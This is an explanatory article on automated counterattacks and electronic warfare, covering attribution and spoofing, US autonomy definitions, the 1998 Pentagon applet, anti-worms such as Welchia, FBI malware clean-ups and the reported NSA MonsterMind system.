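# Delegating targeting decisions to machines in defensive cyber counterattacks and electronic warfare

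## How a defensive system comes to choose a target

Automated counterattack is a defence in which a machine acts against the apparent source of an attack without a person approving that particular action. In computer security, software can trace an intrusion to another machine on the internet and disrupt that machine. In electronic warfare, the military contest over radio signals, a jammer can drown out a hostile radar, and some missiles steer toward a radar's transmissions and destroy it. Armed forces and security agencies have built or considered such systems since at least the late 1990s, largely because attacks can unfold faster than people can respond.

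Much defensive software already acts on its own without causing concern. The legal scholar Haataja (2024) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that a firewall filters the traffic entering a network by preset criteria, normally without users knowing it is there. Unlike a firewall's errors, which mostly harm the network it guards, an error in a counterattack harms someone else.

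### Five responses and the edge of the network

Suppose a government ministry's network comes under attack. Its defensive software can block the incoming traffic or isolate an infected ministry computer before the infection spreads. A false alarm may shut out a legitimate visitor or take a working server offline, but the ministry can reverse either step once it notices. The software can also trace the attack back toward its source. If it finds a source, it can disrupt the computer there by crashing it or cutting its connections. The most extreme response is to destroy data on that computer.

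Any of these steps is an automated response if software takes it without a person's approval, whether the step is blocking traffic at a firewall or wiping a stranger's disk. A response becomes a counterattack when it affects systems other than the defender's own. A hack-back is a counterattack that travels through computer networks to the apparent source of an intrusion. One program can take most of these steps. Haataja imagines a system called Chaos, which a state installs to protect its government networks and critical infrastructure. Chaos first blocks hostile traffic. If that fails to stop the attack, it traces the source and disrupts the computers there, and no official approves the move from one step to the next.

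In *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action*, the policy programme Aspen Digital classes measures inside the defender's network as defence and measures with effects outside it as offence, whatever the motive. It ranks outside actions by severity, from scanning someone else's network, to collecting information, to disruption and damage, to effects that could kill. Counterattacks fall in the disruptive group with sabotage, although Aspen Digital calls them the most permissible kind of cyber attack.

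Tracing is hard to place on either side of that line. A defender can learn a lot from its own traffic records without touching anyone else's systems. It can go further with a beacon, a marked file that reports its location after an intruder has copied and opened it. Aspen Digital's taxonomy lists beacons among the measures that stay within a defender's own systems. But John Carlin, a former US Justice Department lawyer writing on hack-backs in the same Aspen Digital series, puts them in a mixed category because they keep monitoring the attacker beyond the victim's network.

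Carlin's catalogue also contains two tools that react to the theft of a file. A "dye packet" encrypts the stolen data so that the thief cannot read it, and it acts only on the defender's own data. A "booby trap" wipes the memory of whichever computer the file has landed on, so the defender chooses the effect in advance but not the target.

A second distinction is where the affected computer is located. In *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, the policy analyst Herpig (2021) sorts government operations by whether that computer is in the defending state's own jurisdiction, in an ally's, in the country where the attack originates, or somewhere else. The categories don't depend on whether the computer belongs to the attacker or to an innocent third party. In 2021, for example, the FBI obtained a court warrant and removed malicious scripts that a hacking group called Hafnium had left on mail servers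 in the United States. The servers were outside the FBI's network but inside its jurisdiction, and they belonged to the victims. Herpig would ideally limit operations to the state's own jurisdiction, and regards action abroad without the other side's cooperation as a last resort. Herpig also considers whether an effect is reversible. A crashed server can be restarted, but deleted data may be gone for good.

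The usual umbrella term for all this, "active defence", is of little help. Herpig uses it for measures ranging from ordering an internet provider to block traffic to planting malware on the attackers' own machines. The Australian government's cyber security glossary notes, under *Active defence*, that some writers use the term to mean hacking back, and advises readers not to treat the two as the same.

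### The visible source and the attacker

A counterattack must be sent to an address, and the address the defender sees may belong to someone uninvolved in the attack. For example, an attacker in country A might break into a clinic's server in country B and use it to attack a ministry in country C. The ministry's software correctly records that the traffic comes from the clinic, but the clinic's server is a relay, an innocent party's computer through which an attacker routes an attack. Carlin notes that organised hacking groups commonly hide this way behind commercial cloud services, virtual private networks and hijacked routers in homes and small offices.

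Attribution, the work of finding out who is behind an attack, therefore has to answer three questions that are easily confused: which machine sent the traffic, which person directed it, and which state, if any, is responsible. Here the machine is the clinic's server, and the person is someone in country A. The responsible state may be A or another government that hired the attacker, or there may be none. Software that traces a connection may identify the machine correctly without helping to identify the person or the state.

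If the ministry's software crashes the clinic's server, which is relaying the attack, the attack stops at least until the attacker finds another machine, but the clinic loses whatever else the server was doing. A reader commenting on Schneier's *On Hacking Back* (2025) similarly warned that a "soft" shutdown of a hospital computer running some crucial system could seriously harm the people who depend on it, even if the machine itself was undamaged.

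Spoofing can also make the clinic look like the attacker. The attacker doesn't access the clinic's systems, but falsifies the traffic's source address so that it seems to come from the clinic. Because replies also go to the clinic, spoofing is better suited to flooding a network with unwanted traffic than to an intrusion that needs a two-way exchange. In this case, a counterattack on the clinic would achieve nothing, because the clinic has no part in the attack. If the ministry's software automatically strikes back at the apparent source address, the attacker in effect chooses the victim.

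Herpig observes that more time usually improves attribution, but a late response prevents less damage. Herpig's sorting of operations by country also assumes that the attribution is right. Investigators who discover a false flag may find that the operation they had planned against the attacker's country was actually aimed at an ally or a bystander.

### Signals and the objects behind them

Electronic warfare has its own form of this problem. Armed forces depend on radio signals to communicate, navigate and find their opponents, so each side tries to protect its own use of them and deny it to the other. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides this work into three tasks. Electronic warfare support means listening to the transmissions of friendly and enemy forces to identify and catalogue them. Electronic protection keeps a force's own signals usable. Electronic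 attack degrades or denies an opponent's use of the spectrum, and in its wider sense includes weapons that home in on a transmission.

The tasks support one another. Planners use the signals that listeners catalogue to decide what to protect or jam, and jamming an air-defence radar protects aircraft flying past it. Army vehicles carry jammers against roadside bombs that an enemy sets off by radio. Both kinds of jamming attack someone's use of the spectrum for a defensive purpose. A second report, the Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare*, adds deception to the list and uses the word "spoof" for it, as computer security does.

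*Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), an engineer's introduction to radio systems that learn, describes how radars, radios and their jammers work. A radar listens for the echoes of its own transmissions, and a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo. A radio listens for transmissions from others, and a radio jammer overpowers them.

A defensive electronic warfare system has to infer the emitter, such as a radar, radio or jammer, from the energy it receives. In the chain that Haigh describes, the system detects a signal, measures its characteristics and classifies it, sometimes matches it to an individual emitter, and then tries to recognise the intent behind the transmission before choosing an action. On an aircraft, the system might identify a type of radar from a pattern of pulses, infer that the radar belongs to a missile battery, and conclude that the battery is about to fire.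 Each inference can fail. The transmission may come from a decoy or from a friendly unit with similar equipment, and Haigh stresses that surprises are normal in this field. A measured frequency is to an emitter roughly what an internet address is to a computer, and neither reveals who is operating the equipment or why.

The harm from a wrong inference depends on the action that follows. Jamming disrupts receivers, including those of bystanders on the same frequencies, but only until the jammer stops. A missile that homes in on the same signal destroys its source and may kill people nearby.

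### Selecting and engaging

Target selection means deciding which computer, signal or object to act against. Engagement is the action taken against it, such as disrupting, jamming or striking. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The US definitions rest mainly on the human operator's role in these two steps. They appear in the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). In June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update it. The directive does not cover systems for operations in cyberspace, but its terms are useful for them too.

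A person can select the target and leave the engagement to a machine. For example, an analyst at the ministry might study a trace, conclude that a certain server is the right target and tell the software to disrupt it. The Department of Defense still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds and tracks potential targets, ranks the ones an operator has selected, times the shot and guides itself in, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage.

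In practice, an analyst may confirm whatever address appears on the screen with no means of checking it. That analyst has authorised an engagement but contributed little to selecting the target. The think tank CSIS argues on related grounds in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon system and should be regulated as such.

The Department of Defense lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. By that standard, an operator who designates the radar of one known battery has selected a target. If the operator instead authorises attacks on any radar of that model, whatever later picks out the individual radar selects the target.

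Even a properly specific choice of target can be out of date by the time the system acts. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether they may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Computer targets can also change, as when an attacker switches to a different relay or an internet address passes to a new user.

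### Where the person stands

People can take part in an automated defence in three ways. A person can approve each action before it happens, which specialists call being "in the loop". A person can be "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself, with the power to stop it. Or people can only set the rules in advance and leave the system to apply them. Just Security roughly equates approval with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and supervision with its "operator-supervised" one. The Pentagon still counts supervised weapons as autonomous because, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further input.

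Supervision is less useful when operators have less time to intervene. The Department of Defense describes supervised weapons as ones that let operators step in before damage becomes unacceptable. According to Haigh, however, learning radio systems make decisions in milliseconds or less. A supervisor can stop later responses but is unlikely to stop the one in progress, so human control over that response depends on rules set in advance.

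A system's place on this scale can change. Haataja notes that some functions may run autonomously while others do not, and that a system may take over only when its operators lose contact with it. Its place also depends on policy as well as engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone that its maker describes as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, though operators reportedly still approve each strike. US policy may be changing. According to a Bloomberg story of June 2026, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which NDTV carried, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April and now expects a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

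The hard case is when people only write the rules. If a minister approves an instruction to disrupt any computer that sends a certain kind of hostile traffic, and months later the software applies it to a clinic's computer, it is unclear in what sense anyone chose the clinic.

Haataja treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before the system starts instead of while it runs. On this account, even software that learns is pursuing a goal that people gave it, so the minister chose every computer that fits the description. The Pentagon's distinction between a specific group and a general class supports the opposite conclusion, because the minister approved only a class and never considered the clinic. The directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against things that commanders did not intend to target. The software did not malfunction, and the clinic's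 server did send the traffic, so whether the result was intended depends on whether the minister's intention applied to the rule or to the computer.

Supporters of delegation argue that some attacks do their damage before a person can approve a response. They also argue that blocking an attack may leave the attacker free to continue, and that failing to respond can encourage bolder attacks. Some would add that a rule written calmly and tested beforehand may produce better decisions than an operator under pressure.

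Opponents reply that the apparent source is often an innocent party, and that an attacker who understands the rule can direct the response at a victim. They doubt that software can make the legal and political judgements that a justified counterattack requires. They also fear that two automated defences could escalate a conflict before anyone on either side can stop it.

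## Early automated counterattacks: the Pentagon's applet of 1998 and the counter-worms of 2001–2003

In September 1998, activists tried to overload the Pentagon's public website. The Pentagon responded with a program that crashed the browsers taking part, which was one of the earliest known automated counterattacks. Over the next five years, programmers wrote worms that broke into strangers' computers to repair them. Each of these programs acted on any machine that met a condition, such as sending a certain request or having a certain flaw, rather than on a list of chosen machines.

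### FloodNet and the Pentagon's reply

The Electronic Disturbance Theater was a group of artists and activists who supported the Zapatistas, a rebel movement in the Mexican state of Chiapas. It opposed US backing for the Mexican government and, according to Route Fifty's *DOD bites back at hackers preying on its Web servers*, Defense Department funding of the School of the Americas, a US military training school. Its protest, which it called a virtual sit-in, targeted the Pentagon's public site, DefenseLink, and the websites of the Frankfurt Stock Exchange and the Mexican president, Ernesto Zedillo.

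To take part, a person only had to open the group's web page. The page loaded FloodNet, a Java applet (a small program that runs inside a browser), which kept sending requests to the target sites as long as the browser stayed open. One browser has little effect on a server, but many at once can overwhelm it.

Reports from the time disagree on the date of the attack and on how FloodNet worked. Route Fifty dates the attack to 7 September, while Government Executive's *DoD launches Internet counterattack* and Schwartau (1999), in *Cyber-civil disobedience*, give 9 September. The later date is more likely, since two accounts share it and Schwartau had interviewed Ricardo Dominguez, a member of the group that ran FloodNet. Dominguez said that the program ran a search on the target's own search engine every nine seconds, the only exact figure given. Government Executive says it tried to reach the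 site "every few seconds", and Route Fifty describes repeated page reloads without giving an interval.

The group had announced the protest beforehand, so the Pentagon had time to prepare. Schwartau's Pentagon sources said the Defense Information Systems Agency, which has experience with both defensive and offensive tools, directed the response. According to Government Executive, Pentagon specialists wrote a program that recognised the activists' requests as they arrived. For each request, the Pentagon's computers sent back a second program that shut down the browser on the requesting machine.

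Accounts of what users saw also vary. Dominguez described an applet named "hostileapplet" that ran a row of coffee cups and the word "ACK" across the bottom of the screen until FloodNet froze and the browser crashed. Susan Hansen, a Pentagon spokeswoman, said only that browsers received a message that the group's server was unavailable, though another defence official confirmed to Route Fifty that the Pentagon had aimed a hostile applet at the attackers. In a student paper, *Counter-Attacks for Cybersecurity Threats*, Hoskins, Liu and Relkuntwar (2005) wrote that the applet forced people's machines to reboot. Neither Schwartau nor the two news reports mention a reboot, so a crashed browser is the best-supported effect.

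The page loaded FloodNet automatically, and applets of this kind could run without the user knowing. Government Executive describes the people who received the Pentagon's reply as activists, and many of them surely were, but a reporter or student who opened the page out of curiosity would have sent the same requests as a protester and received the same reply. The Pentagon's program could recognise a request from FloodNet but could not determine why someone had opened the page. The reports don't mention any action against the server that distributed FloodNet.

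Spoofing was a minor concern here, because a browser has to receive the page it requests. The Pentagon's staff were preparing for one announced protest, knew what its traffic looked like, and had chosen the response in advance. They left the software to pick out the individual browsers.

The counterattack was probably unnecessary. Defence officials said that FloodNet had little apparent effect on DefenseLink, which could mean that the counterattack worked. However, the Frankfurt exchange also reported little or no effect, and Route Fifty mentions no counterattack there. If FloodNet was that weak, ignoring or blocking its requests might have been enough. The counterattack also didn't discourage the group, which promised a second round of protests between 16 September and 12 October and released FloodNet to the public on 1 January 1999.

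The legal complaint was that the armed forces had acted against civilians at home. Schwartau called it the first known cyber counter-offensive by the US military against people within the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the military from domestic law enforcement. Critics could argue that the police and the courts should have dealt with any lawbreaking by the protesters. The obvious reply is that the Pentagon was protecting its own server, not enforcing the law. Schwartau found heated disagreement in Washington over whether the act applied to cyberspace at all.

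The group considered suing and was in talks with a lawyer in Seattle. In *Offense vs. Defense*, another student paper, Anderson, Lum and Walha (2005) observed that the counterattacks they had studied, including this one, had caused controversy but no criminal charges. The problem may also have extended abroad. The protest was part of a project launched at a festival in Linz, Austria, and none of the reports mentions a check on browsers' locations, so visitors in other countries probably received the same reply.

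A little over a year later, a Californian hosting company called Conxion aimed a counterattack more narrowly. The Electrohippies, a British activist group, were flooding a World Trade Organization website that Conxion hosted. According to Anderson and colleagues, Conxion traced the traffic to the group's own server and sent it back, swamping the server for several hours. Still, many IT professionals said they would not do the same for fear of hitting a bystander. Hoskins and colleagues point out that the method would have failed if the activists had falsified their source addresses.

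### Worms written to fight worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in widely used software. Because it spreads without its author's help, it needs a way to find new machines. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, classifies worms partly by how they discover and select their targets. The programs that people wrote to fight worms also differ in this way.

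In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worm spread through unpatched Microsoft web servers. A second worm, Code Red II, also left a back door through which others could get into each infected machine. Contributors to Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws, were already debating a "good worm" in July. One of them, Ryan, had always opposed the idea but was now willing to consider it, because nothing else seemed able to fix a problem of that size. Ryan did not expect people ever to agree on how to do it, and thought that either a government or some hacker would end up deciding for everyone, neither of which appealed to Ryan.

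Hoskins and colleagues describe two designs that followed, CRclean and Code Green. CRclean waited on a computer until an infected machine probed it. It then entered that machine through the back door Code Red II had left, loaded a program to stop the worm, and installed a copy of itself to wait for the next probe. Code Green instead scanned the internet for servers with the flaw that Code Red exploited, installed Microsoft's patch on them, and closed any back doors.

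Both programs altered other people's computers without permission, but they selected them on different grounds. CRclean entered only machines that had just tried to infect another computer, so it was a form of hack-back. Code Green required only that a machine be vulnerable, even if it had never harmed anyone. Under the Pentagon's later standard for weapons, all the servers in the world with the same flaw would count as a general class, not a specific group.

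Waiting also puts less strain on the network. Hoskins and colleagues judged that an anti-worm that scans clears an infection fastest but also does the most damage, because of the traffic it creates. One that waits does far less harm, though it leaves a copy of itself on every machine it treats. They also described a version that leaves nothing behind, in which a sensor on the defender's network detects an attack and neutralises the worm on the attacking machine.

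Anderson and colleagues report that the security writer Timothy Mullen proposed an even smaller intervention, which would make a minor, reversible change to any machine that was attacking others, such as blocking the connection the worm used to spread. Mullen dismissed concern for the owners' rights and argued that the rights at stake belonged to the people whose systems these neglected machines were attacking. This argument is reasonable for CRclean, whose targets were all doing harm. It is weaker for Code Green, because a machine with a flaw isn't necessarily attacking anyone, and its owner may have a good reason for not yet installing the patch.

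It isn't clear how widely anyone used these programs. Someone calling themselves Herbert HexXer posted the code for Code Green to Bugtraq on 1 September 2001. According to HITB's *Automatic patching* (2001), HexXer left readers to assemble and run the code themselves, and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. A day later, on a mailing list for security incidents, someone asked about an unfamiliar web request that looked like an attempt to fight Code Red. Segitz (2001), in *Wierd .ida request*, replied that it left a file on the desktop whose name was a request to patch the system. So some anti-Code Red program was apparently in use, though the exchange doesn't identify it or show how many computers it reached. Weaver and Ellis, two worm researchers, later cited Code Green as an example of a worm written to clean up an infection, and Welchia as one that was actually released.

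### Welchia

The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August 2003 and exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch in mid-July. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later and used the same flaw. Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, reported that Welchia could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software.

According to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, Welchia then took control of the computer, deleted Blaster if it was there, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It also scanned the network for more computers to enter, and it took over machines whether or not they had Blaster.

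The worst documented damage to a single network was at the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which connected the US Navy's shore bases. Welchia reached it at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August, according to a Navy statement reported by IT World Canada. The worm affected only the unclassified part of the network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs and clogged e-mail and some shared drives. Captain Chris Christopher, a senior official on the intranet project, said in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) that Welchia had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

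Some early accounts made the damage sound worse. The Navy corrected statements that the network had gone offline. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that it never fully crashed and that people could still use programs on their own desktops. Weaver's *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), posted to the Bugtraq list, relayed a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable. The Navy had moved about 97,000 users onto the network by then, so 50,000 PCs would be closer to half, although the numbers of users and PCs may not match exactly. The Navy and its contractors had contained the worm by Wednesday morning.

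Blaster hadn't affected this network. The Navy had updated its antivirus software in time to recognise Blaster, but Symantec, which supplied the software, had no update for Welchia until the Monday night, when thousands of machines already had the worm. The Navy was also about to install the same patch that Welchia carried. It had spent the previous weeks testing the patch because earlier ones had caused trouble and it wanted to be sure before changing so many systems at once. Welchia found machines with a flaw and forced the patch on them. It could not take account of the Navy's reason for waiting or the absence of Blaster.

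The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped well with Blaster, but its network couldn't handle the load from Welchia, a senior security official there told Nextgov. The official blamed the department's slow patching and said there was no excuse for it. Many experts agreed that poor patching was a primary reason the worm succeeded. But Welchia was still not a good remedy, since most federal agencies had avoided serious disruption from Blaster the week before.

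CBS News reported that Welchia also caused disruption outside the federal government. It disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, so staff at Vancouver airport had to check passengers in by hand, and long queues formed. In Kentucky it interfered with state computers that handled vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. Rodney Murphy, of the state's technology office, said that the worm did nothing very harmful to the PC itself. However, its network scans could slow a workstation until it was practically unusable. Vincent Weafer, of Symantec, said that Welchia was making it harder for many administrators to clean up after Blaster.

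Most of the harm came from Welchia's search for targets. The repair may have worked as intended on most machines, but thousands of computers were scanning for others to repair at the same time, and the traffic slowed the network for everyone, including people whose computers were already patched. A trial on a handful of machines would have shown Welchia removing Blaster but could easily have missed the slowdown. A program that only responded to attacks, like CRclean, would have produced much less traffic.

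Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Anderson and colleagues added that such a worm is hard to stop even after every machine has the patch, and that it is likely to arrive too late. In simulations, hours passed between the detection of a hostile worm and the release of a cure, while researchers had calculated that the fastest possible worms could infect nearly every vulnerable machine in about 1.2 seconds. Hoskins and colleagues suggested that rival anti-worms might attack each other and that criminals might adapt a well-made one for their own use.

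### Clean-ups with a court's permission

Governments also access private computers to remove malicious software, as the FBI did with the Hafnium scripts in 2021. These operations are counterattacks only in the broadest sense because, like Code Green and Welchia, they act on victims' machines. Some of the largest also select machines that meet a condition, but with a judge's approval and much tighter limits.

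In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had deleted the program PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The hacking group Mustang Panda, which the department says the Chinese government paid, had used PlugX to control computers and steal files. This version spread through USB drives, and most owners didn't know they had it.

A computer infected with PlugX would contact a particular server and wait for instructions. French law enforcement had gained access to that server. Sekoia, a French security company, had found that PlugX contained a built-in command to delete itself, which anyone in control of the server could send. Under the FBI's plan, set out in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the server would request the internet address of each infected machine that made contact and send the deletion command to those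 in the United States.

A federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania approved a warrant that described the target machines, because no list of the 4,258 existed when the operation began. It covered any computer in the United States that carried this version of PlugX, contacted the server and answered the request for its address. A federal rule allows one judge to issue such a warrant when hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In another botnet case, the Justice Department cited an explanation of that rule that expressly refers to the possibility of investigators installing software on large numbers of victims' computers under a single warrant.

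In a sense, nobody examined the individual machines here either. The FBI asked for permission to act at any hour so that it could send the command whenever a computer contacted the server. This condition was the main protection against mistakes. Infected machines made contact themselves, so the FBI did not need to scan for them, and a computer without PlugX could not carry out the command. Welchia's condition also matched uninfected computers, which Welchia could change just as easily.

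The judge's warrant let the FBI delete the files and settings that PlugX had created and stop the program, but not copy the contents of people's files or make other changes to their computers. The FBI tested the deletion command beforehand and told the court that it did not affect legitimate functions or files or send back any of the owner's content. The affidavit gives no details of the tests, so it is hard to know how many kinds of computer they covered. Using a command already built into PlugX probably reduced the risk, since investigators didn't have to write new software for thousands of unfamiliar machines.

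Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI had to apply again to continue, which gave the court a chance to reconsider. The FBI obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. When applying for the ninth, it told the judge that it had sent the command to thousands of addresses and was still finding infected machines at a steady rate. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but that isn't a count of infected computers, because one computer can use several addresses over time.

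National borders were a less certain limit. The FBI's rule was to act only on machines in the United States, but it relied on internet addresses, which the affidavit acknowledges show a computer's location only "within limits". Other countries chose their own targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that ten countries carried out clean-ups through a website that Sekoia built, where officials selected the networks or ranges of addresses to treat. If an infected machine's address matched, the server sent the command automatically. It sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address, possibly because several computers shared an address or some machines picked up PlugX again from a USB drive. Sekoia had also worked out a method that would have cleaned the drives as well, but the campaign mostly used the simple deletion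 command because it was less intrusive.

The FBI relied on a judge's approval instead of asking the owners for consent, and some owners might have objected. It asked the court to delay telling them, arguing that publicity could prompt the hackers to change PlugX before the work was finished. It then notified them through their internet providers.

More recent operations have gone further than deleting a program. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI changed settings on home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over in more than 23 states. The FBI's commands collected evidence, removed the Russian settings and closed the route the intruders had used. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the operation covered thousands of routers and that the owners didn't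 know beforehand. Closing the intruders' route was similar to what Welchia did when it installed a patch, but the FBI acted only on routers that the Russians had already compromised, and the government tested the commands extensively on the affected models and their software. Owners could undo the changes by resetting the router.

Authorities can also disrupt a network of infected machines without a mass repair. In September 2026, the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* described an operation against Sality, malware that had been infecting computers since 2003. Governments seized internet domains linked to it, and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted the connections the infected machines used to pass on commands. The announcement doesn't mention deleting anything from victims' computers. Instead, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is working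 with internet providers to identify infections and help owners deal with them. This is slower, and some owners will probably never act, but it lets owners decide what changes are made to their computers.

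## MonsterMind: a reported NSA system for automatic counterattack

In August 2014, Edward Snowden described an American system, code-named MonsterMind, that would strike back at foreign cyberattacks without a person's approval. Snowden had worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US military networks, and had leaked many of its secret documents the year before. MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have acted against computers abroad with nobody approving the individual targets, whereas the FBI needed a fresh warrant every 14 days just to delete the PlugX malware from American computers.

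### What Snowden described

Snowden gave the account in Moscow to James Bamford, a journalist who had written three books about the NSA. According to Bamford's *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World* (2014), a cover story in Wired magazine, Snowden came across the programme, then still "in the works", while learning about the agency's data centre in Utah.

MonsterMind would have constantly scanned traffic for patterns that matched known or suspected attacks, stopped any attack it found from entering the country, and then launched a counterattack with no human involved. Bamford notes that programs to detect and block attacks had existed for decades, so only the automatic counterattack was new.

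A companion article, Zetter's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014), explains how the detection might work. Algorithms would analyse metadata, the records of which machines connected to which and when, to separate normal from malicious traffic. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Zetter that thousands of connections from one place to one machine might indicate an attack. A defender who already knows an opponent's tools may also be able to match a traffic pattern to one of them.

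Zetter also explains why a counterattack on the source might give longer protection than a block, since an attacker can alter malicious code until it gets past the filter. Snowden did not specify what the counterattack would be, but Zetter mentions two possibilities, disabling the attacking computer or disabling only the malicious tools on it. If the computer is a relay, the second option might leave its innocent owner with a working machine.

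### One source and many retellings

Almost everything public about MonsterMind comes from Snowden. Bamford had separate access to Snowden's archive, but the article quotes no documents about MonsterMind. It also doesn't make clear whether Snowden had read about the programme or heard about it from a colleague. The day after publication, a reader commenting on Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) asked whether there were any slides on it.

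The two Wired articles also differ on whether MonsterMind would fire back automatically. Bamford writes that it would, whereas Zetter writes that Snowden suggested it could one day be designed to. Zetter adds that it isn't clear whether MonsterMind exists at all. As described, it resembled the government's Einstein programs, which scan traffic to federal networks for attacks, and Plan X, a $110 million Pentagon research program. Plan X aimed to map the internet and let the military launch pre-programmed responses at great speed. Zetter could not rule out that Plan X and MonsterMind were the same program.

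Some other outlets made the story sound more certain. SecurityWeek attributed the news to a leaked document, and the presenter of PBS News Hour's *Snowden supporters fear Americans will lose interest NSA fatigue* told viewers that the government "ran" the programme. Bamford's article supports neither statement. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described the programme only as a plan.

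The NSA declined to discuss the specifics. Its spokeswoman, Vanee Vines, said only that Snowden should talk to the Justice Department and return to the United States to face the charges. The agency would probably have given that answer whether or not the programme existed.

The best supporting evidence appeared five months later, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published internal NSA slides from 2011. The slides, *TUTELAGE* (2015), describe a system of the same name that guarded the points where Pentagon networks meet the internet. It could block traffic, slow it, redirect it to a safe server or alter its contents in transit. In February 2011 it was operating against 28 categories of threat. Analysts who learned of an attack in advance could prepare a tailored defence. They did this in 2009 against a group they called Byzantine Hades, and in October 2010 TUTELAGE stopped that group's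 malicious e-mail to four users, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Under "future capabilities", the slides include a link from TUTELAGE to QUANTUM, a set of NSA tools for breaking into computers. An alert from TUTELAGE would "enable offensive action in adversary space". So some people at the NSA wanted to connect their defensive sensors to offensive tools, which makes Snowden's account more plausible. But the slides don't mention MonsterMind, and they don't show whether anyone built the link or whether a person would have reviewed an alert before QUANTUM acted on it.

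The slides also show how cautious the working system was. TUTELAGE automatically blocked an address that sent enough packets containing phrases typical of a well-known flooding tool. Other blocks needed human approval. When staff found two new internet domains that an intruder's malware would contact, they asked US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, for permission to block them. Finding the domains, getting approval and blocking them took just under three hours. A week later, a similar request took less than 20 minutes. Letting software attack foreign computers would have been a considerable change for an organisation that sought approval to block two domains.

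### Watching everything that comes in

Snowden objected to the surveillance as well as the counterattack. A filter can only detect an attack in traffic it examines, so a filter for the whole country has to examine everything. Snowden argued that the NSA would need secret access to virtually all private communications from abroad to people in the United States, and that this would violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches and seizures. A House subcommittee had raised a similar concern in 2010, concluding that tracing every interaction was "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional", according to The Christian Science Monitor.

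Documents published in 2015 show that the NSA had already begun part of this work. *New Snowden Documents Reveal Secret Memos Expanding Spying* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2015) reports that Justice Department lawyers approved it in two secret memos in 2012. The NSA could search internet cables on American soil, without a warrant, for addresses and patterns of malicious code that it could tie to foreign governments. Schneier likens this to an ordinary intrusion detection system (IDS) in the title of *NSA Running a Massive IDS on the Internet Backbone* (2015). The NSA acknowledged in an internal document that these searches "pull in a lot". One reason is that anyone who monitors data flowing to a hacker also copies whatever the hacker is stealing, which may include Americans' private e-mails.

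The government replied that this was lawful foreign intelligence. Congress had authorised warrantless collection in 2008 as long as the targets were foreigners abroad. Scanning metadata and discarding most of it is arguably less intrusive than reading messages, although the people whose traffic passes through the filter cannot check what the agency keeps.

Snowden's privacy objection applies even to a national filter that only blocks attacks, because it would need the same access to traffic as one that strikes back. A counterattack does not require that access, since the Pentagon counterattacked FloodNet in 1998 after examining only the requests that reached its own website. Limiting a system to the government's own networks would therefore answer most of the privacy objection, but the system could still hit the wrong computer.

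### How an accurate detector hits the wrong machines

Attacks are rare compared with harmless traffic, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The following example is hypothetical because there are no public figures for MonsterMind's accuracy.

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 suspicious events, of which 100 are real attacks. If it detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, it will catch 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms will be for real attacks. The false alarms might come from a university surveying the internet, or a company whose faulty software keeps retrying a connection.

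If p is the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on the ratio of f to p. Here f is ten times p, so there are roughly ten false alarms for every real one.

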